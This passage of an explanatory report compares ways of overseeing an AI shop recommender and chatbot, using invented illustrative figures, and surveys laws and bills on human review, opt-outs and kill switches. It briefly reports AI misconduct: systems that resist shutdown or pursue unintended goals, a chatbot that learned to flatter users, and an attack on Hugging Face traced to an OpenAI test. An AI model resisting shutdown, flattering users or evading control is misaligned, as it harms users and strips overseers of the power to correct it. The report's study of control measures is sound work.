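None of this requires a person to approve each novel a shop recommends. For weapons, Adewumi and colleagues cite a proposal for "meaningful human control" that includes the power to suspend an attack. The case for full automation depends on each decision being minor and the system keeping to its task. The two positions conflict mainly over systems that make small decisions but can widen their own task, such as an agent that starts by reordering stock and goes on to negotiate contracts.

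### Four ways to use people

An organisation can review every output, a random sample, or only the outputs that a classifier flags. It can also review nothing and rely on its ability to halt the system. To compare these options, suppose that 10 of the chatbot's 20 harmful replies an hour concern self-harm and the other 10 make false statements about refunds. The classifier flags nine of the self-harm replies, none of the refund replies and 20 harmless replies. The software holds each reply selected for review until someone has read it, and reviewers recognise half of the harmful replies they read.

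The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which a faulty update makes another 1% of replies, or 200 an hour, misstate the returns policy. All these figures are invented.

| Form of oversight | Replies read per hour | Harmful replies stopped per hour, out of 20 | Average time until a reviewer recognises a reply affected by the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 20,000 | 10 | Less than a minute |
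| Random sample of 1% | 200 | 0.1 | About an hour |
| Review of flagged replies | 29 | 4.5 | Never |
| Halt only | 0 | 0 | Never, so the shop depends on complaints |

Reviewing every reply stops the most harm and can catch an isolated mistake before it reaches anyone. At a minute per reply, this would take more than 330 people, and half of the harmful replies would still get through.

Reviewing flagged replies stops nearly half as many with about half an hour's work, but it can't catch kinds of error the classifier doesn't recognise. Flagged cases may also be the ones where people need the most help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but had no significant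 effect where it was wrong.

Sampling stops almost nothing directly, but it can reveal problems nobody expected, such as the faulty returns policy. A shop that combined sampling with review of flagged replies would need about four people on duty, and they could halt the system when the sample showed a new fault.

All four methods can miss a pattern such as the steady promotion of sugary drinks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which a person evaluates a group of related actions at once. For the recommender, the reviewer might look at everything it showed one group of customers in a week.

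They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If the shop plants 40 bad replies in a month and a reviewer finds 12, the shop has direct evidence that the review is weak and can give the reviewer a break or more training. The software must remove the planted replies before they reach customers. The tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use the results for other purposes.

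### The people a halt depends on

Evidence against having a human review each decision is not by itself evidence against letting a human halt the system. A judge has to know something about the defendant that the algorithm missed in order to improve on a bail recommendation. An engineer deciding whether to halt the shop's recommender only has to see that it is doing more harm than the bestseller list would, and if the engineer is wrong, customers see bestsellers for an hour.

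But a halt still depends on human attention. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control requires a continuing cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and that an off switch provides only the means to intervene. Staff who watch a system that almost never fails are in the position Bainbridge described. They may miss a silent fault as easily as the programmers did, or overlook a warning, as Knight Capital's staff did.

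People respond well to visible failures, so the shop can make silent faults visible, for example by attaching an alarm to the threshold it has set for slimming products. It also needs someone willing to act on the alarm. Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving oversight to a person who benefits when the AI's output goes through, so the shop shouldn't leave the decision to a manager whose bonus depends on sales from the recommender.

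Practice can counter the loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The shop could switch from the recommender to the bestseller list for an hour each month, on an ordinary day. This would test whether the engineer on duty knows how to halt the recommender and whether the page still works without it. If an hour costs $2,000 in lost sales, the drills would cost $24,000 a year.

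## What the law requires

The law could help the customer who keeps seeing slimming products in four ways: by giving her a human review of her case, by giving her a setting that turns off personal suggestions, by requiring the shop to be able to switch its recommender off, or by letting an authority order the shop to switch it off. As of December 2026, laws provide each of these, but mostly for systems other than an ordinary shop's recommender or chatbot. Guidance from Singapore and ASEAN does cover shop recommenders and chatbots, but it is voluntary.

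### A right to human review

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is software that refuses a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

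According to Baum and Laux, lawyers widely read the article as requiring a human in the loop, but its exceptions require less. A bank that relies on the applicant's consent can refuse a loan automatically, and an employee reviews the case only if the applicant asks. By then the refusal has taken effect, so the applicant has a right to have it corrected but not to have it checked beforehand.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the decision was the bank's. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal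 counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it hadn't calculated it.

The judgment makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk consider the score before refusing credit. It doesn't settle how heavily a lender must rely on the score for the article to apply, so a bank whose clerks overrule one low score in three may or may not be covered.

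If the shop's software rejects a customer's application to pay later, Article 22 probably applies. A product suggestion has no legal effect, and usually little other effect. The EU's data protection authorities took this view of most targeted advertising in guidelines adopted in 2018, but they made an exception for companies that use knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans. The slimming product is fairly close to that example, but the shop doesn't know about the customer's eating disorder, so she has an arguable case at best.

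The chatbot's false answer about returns isn't a decision of this kind either. If the chatbot itself refused a refund, that would be a decision, but hardly a significant one for a $25 product. A European customer in Jake Moffatt's position would do better to rely on consumer or contract law.

Colorado will have a similar right from January 2027. A consumer who suffers an adverse outcome from an automated decision will be able to request human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Perez supports the way such laws let people contest a decision without halting the model, because someone refused a bank loan wants the loan. However, correcting one refusal does not help other applicants unless somebody notices a pattern.

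### A right to switch a function off

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommenders on online platforms, which are services such as social networks and marketplaces that store information from their users and make it public. Under Article 27, a platform must explain in its terms and conditions which factors matter most in its ranking and how users can change them. If it offers several rankings, users must be able to choose between them from the page where the ranked list appears.

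Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated evaluation of a person from personal data. A list of the week's bestsellers would qualify. If a customer chose that list, her history would no longer affect whether she saw the slimming product, but she might still see it because it sells well.

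These duties apply to a shop only if it displays other sellers' offers, because a shop that sells only its own stock is not a platform. Small companies are exempt even from explaining their rankings. The retailer Zalando sells both its own stock and other companies' goods, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld its classification as a very large platform because of the other sellers.

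Very large platforms must also assess the risks their recommenders pose, including to people's physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Such an assessment could reveal a pattern of recommending slimming products that no individual customer would notice. This duty comes closest to what the shop's customer needs, but most shops are far too small to be covered.

She may have another option under the GDPR. Article 21 lets anyone object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company, whatever its size, then has to stop. It is less clear whether suggestions on a shop's own home page count as direct marketing, though there is a good argument that they do.

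China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 2022, require providers to offer either a version not based on personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. The rules have no threshold of 45 million users. Perez leaves them out of his survey of AI law because they govern one application rather than AI systems in general, so it understates how much law there is on recommenders.

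All these rights depend on the customer knowing that the list is personalised, finding the setting and wanting to use it. In a bad week, someone recovering from an eating disorder may want to see the slimming product and so leave the setting unchanged.

### A duty to be able to halt

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known stop requirement. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The provider must build this in. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 requires a switch, whereas lawyers usually read Article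 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The list includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, but not product recommendation or customer service. From December 2027, the shop will therefore need a way to stop software that screens a few dozen job applicants, but it will not need one for a recommender that reaches millions of customers.

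| EU rule | Does it reach the shop's recommender? | Does it reach the shop's customer-service chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: human intervention in significant automated decisions | Rarely | Only if it makes a significant decision itself |
| DSA, Article 27: explain the ranking | Only if other sellers use the site and the company isn't small | Not when it answers questions about orders or returns |
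| DSA, Article 38: offer a version without profiling | Only if the site is a very large platform | Not when it answers questions about orders or returns |
| AI Act, Article 50: tell people that they are talking to a machine | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e): build in a stop | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(5): suspend a risky system | No | No |

Even a deployer bound by Article 26(5) may struggle to know when to suspend a system. Perez points out that the deployer monitors the system against instructions the provider wrote, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find risks those instructions miss. NEDA, the charity that offered the chatbot Tessa, had a similar problem when it relied on a trial of an earlier version.

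American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages and an injunction.

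SB 243 doesn't require anyone to read the conversation, take it over or end it. It also excludes bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't require the shop's chatbot to give the customer a crisis number. How far the law applies to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT depends partly on how courts interpret "social needs".

Perez counts thirteen such statutes in twelve states. All require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer users in crisis to help. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid statements designed to discourage a user from taking a break, but no state requires the operator to end a conversation. If ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to crisis resources as often as OpenAI says, it repeatedly did what these laws require on referrals, but the laws might also have required OpenAI to prevent some of the replies his parents describe.

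The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not pass, would have gone much further. After a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote and decided what to do. If the figures in the Raine complaint are right, this would probably have brought a person into Adam's case. The moderator would have worked for the operator, so the operator would have had to keep trained people on duty at night or leave a user in crisis with a chatbot that would not reply. To make the pause less harsh, the bill would have forbidden operators to describe it as a punishment.

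China has regulated human-like interaction services, such as companion chatbots, since 15 July 2026. According to Perez, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the chatbot's functions or stop the service, and must store the records. It must also plan ahead for the end of the service and notify users before it closes. Such notice would have mattered to the people who lost GPT-4o overnight in August 2025.

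A December 2025 draft of these rules required providers to have a person take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Perez doesn't mention a takeover in the final version, but the requirement may have survived, since he writes about halting systems rather than handling crises and leaves out measures that suspend the service for one user. It would be stricter than anything in the American statutes, and would reduce users' privacy by letting staff read their conversations.

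### A power to order a halt

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, as well as international texts. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems.

| Instrument | Who can order or must carry out a halt | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer must suspend a risky high-risk system. National authorities can have a system withdrawn, and the European Commission can do so for a general-purpose model | The deployer's use, or availability on the market |
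| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI content | That customer's use |
| China's rules on generative AI (2023) | The provider must stop illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service | The content or the service |
| China's rules on human-like interaction (2026) | The provider must act on a major security threat, and regulators can order a halt if it refuses to correct faults | The service |
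| South Korea's informatisation law | The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent death or injury, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause | The running system |
| South Korea's AI law (2026) | The science minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties | The company's provision of the system |
| Vietnam's AI law | The developer and provider must act after a serious incident, and state agencies can require a suspension | The running system |

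Seven out of forty understates how common binding requirements are in law. Thirteen of the forty instruments are very similar statutes on companion chatbots. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards and company frameworks, most of which couldn't legally bind anyone. If the chatbot statutes count as one and those twelve are excluded, seven of the remaining sixteen national and regional instruments have a binding requirement.

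But Perez's criticism doesn't depend on the number. Only the EU's law, South Korea's informatisation law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a running system. Public authorities in the EU can have a system withdrawn or disabled, but they can't themselves use the stop that Article 14 requires. None of the seven fully settles how several organisations should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve or when they may restart.

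Stopping the shop's payment agent may require three companies to coordinate, with one stopping the model, another revoking the agent's credentials and a third shutting down the server that runs its program. Each step alone leaves something running. Perez finds no law that provides for halting an agent at several such points at once, or that requires anyone to confirm that it has stopped. The EU's Act mostly prescribes an order of notifications. Providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and two in the most urgent cases.

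There are also few rules on what must be preserved when a system is stopped. China's 2026 measures require the provider to store records when it limits or stops a service, but no legal instrument specifies what else must be kept. If an engineer cuts the power, the logs that would explain the fault may be lost. A company usually has to rely on its own judgement about restarts, as OpenAI did after rolling back GPT-4o.

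Regulators' existing powers may not cover an ordinary recommender. Under Articles 79 and 82 of the AI Act, a national authority can demand changes to a system that breaks the Act and presents a risk, or to a high-risk system that presents a risk despite complying. A shop's recommender isn't high-risk and has few duties under the Act, so the authority usually has no grounds to order changes. One possible exception is the Act's ban on AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation and causes significant harm. A customer with an eating disorder could argue that the ban covers her, but she would find it difficult to win against a shop that didn't know of her illness.

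The United States has no federal law on halting AI. An executive order of June 2026 assigns tasks in AI security but does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. That month, the government had to use export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours, but neither law gives that authority the power to halt the model.

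### The American kill-switch bills

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) also describes a duty to be able to throttle a system, but the draft text only requires the Department of Homeland Security to consider imposing that duty.

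After a "covered incident", the department could order any of these measures. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day. The bill deals with preservation and confirmation better than the laws already in force, but it sets no conditions for a restart.

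The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only companies that offer these systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The department would update these definitions annually. A shop's recommender would almost certainly fall below both thresholds. The shop's chatbot might run on a model that the bill covers, but the duty would then fall on the model's provider, not the shop.

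A large chatbot service such as ChatGPT would presumably qualify, but most of the harms chatbots have caused would not let the department order a halt. Unintended conduct counts as an incident if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge killed nine people, including the attacker, and it would be hard to prove that the chatbot caused it. It is also unclear whether deaths after separate conversations could be counted together. The department could also order a halt if a system resists shutdown or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. Someone could try to argue that a chatbot that learned to flatter its users is pursuing such a goal, though the bill's examples are about systems that escape control.

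The bill may also miss the kind of incident that made it topical. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem and notes that Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The draft is dated 13 July, more than a week before that disclosure, so it is very unlikely that it was written with the attack in mind.

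Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any "advanced AI model" sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into "drug prescription analysis". Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected this as a delay. Eight days later, Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name.

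Paul's objection has some merit against a bill that doesn't define its scope clearly, but much less against Lieu's bill, which sets thresholds. An off switch for ordinary software also costs little, because engineers can usually shut the software down already. Most of the expense would come from proving to a regulator that the switch works and that patients or customers have a fallback.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 15 September, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding AI agents on an organisation's network, checking who built them, monitoring them and controlling them. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, the sponsors worry about agents that employees or outside suppliers introduce without the organisation knowing. The institute's standards are normally voluntary.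 They could help a shop control its payment agent, but would do little about the shop's product list or its answers to customers.

The most restrictive proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a new federal department that could order potentially dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or disabled. This bill also targets the most capable models.

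None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Lieu's bill was still in committee on 26 November, though he hoped to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Democrats will then control both houses under a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support for kill switches in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues suggest that the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

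### California's order and the British reply

On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a panel of experts to draft a guide to AI safety. According to The Indian Express (2026), the panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems and study how one might work. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the new order, the panel will give advice, but companies don't yet have to build a switch.

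Critics of kill switches think they would fail or do harm. The Indian Express reports that most experts consider them impractical, because AI runs in many data centres with backup systems and because hackers could take over the switch. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses, especially if the authorities act too aggressively or without clear standards. These are good reasons to prefer partial halts and tested fallbacks, but they don't show that a company should be unable to stop its own service.

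The argument for a legal duty is that companies often don't voluntarily prepare a way to stop their AI systems. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in such findings, but the result is consistent with Perez's incidents, in many of which a stop was missing or went unused. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that a requirement would let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of a supplier's assurances.

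The UK government has rejected calls from MPs for a legal power to trigger an emergency shutdown. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, which relays a BBC report, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying it "cannot simply turn AI off". Blocking a model or shutting down infrastructure in Britain would not stop people from developing, hosting and misusing the same model elsewhere. The government also implied that developers are responsible for building in safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that a national switch would offer little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States, and thinks cooperation between companies might do more. But the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones had warned that British regulators have no quick legal way to force a shutdown.

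The government's argument is strong if the danger is a system that can attack Britain from abroad. It is much weaker for chatbots and recommenders, which harm people by talking to them or choosing what they see. If a chatbot gives British users dangerous medical advice, blocking the service in Britain protects most of them, even though the model still runs in California.
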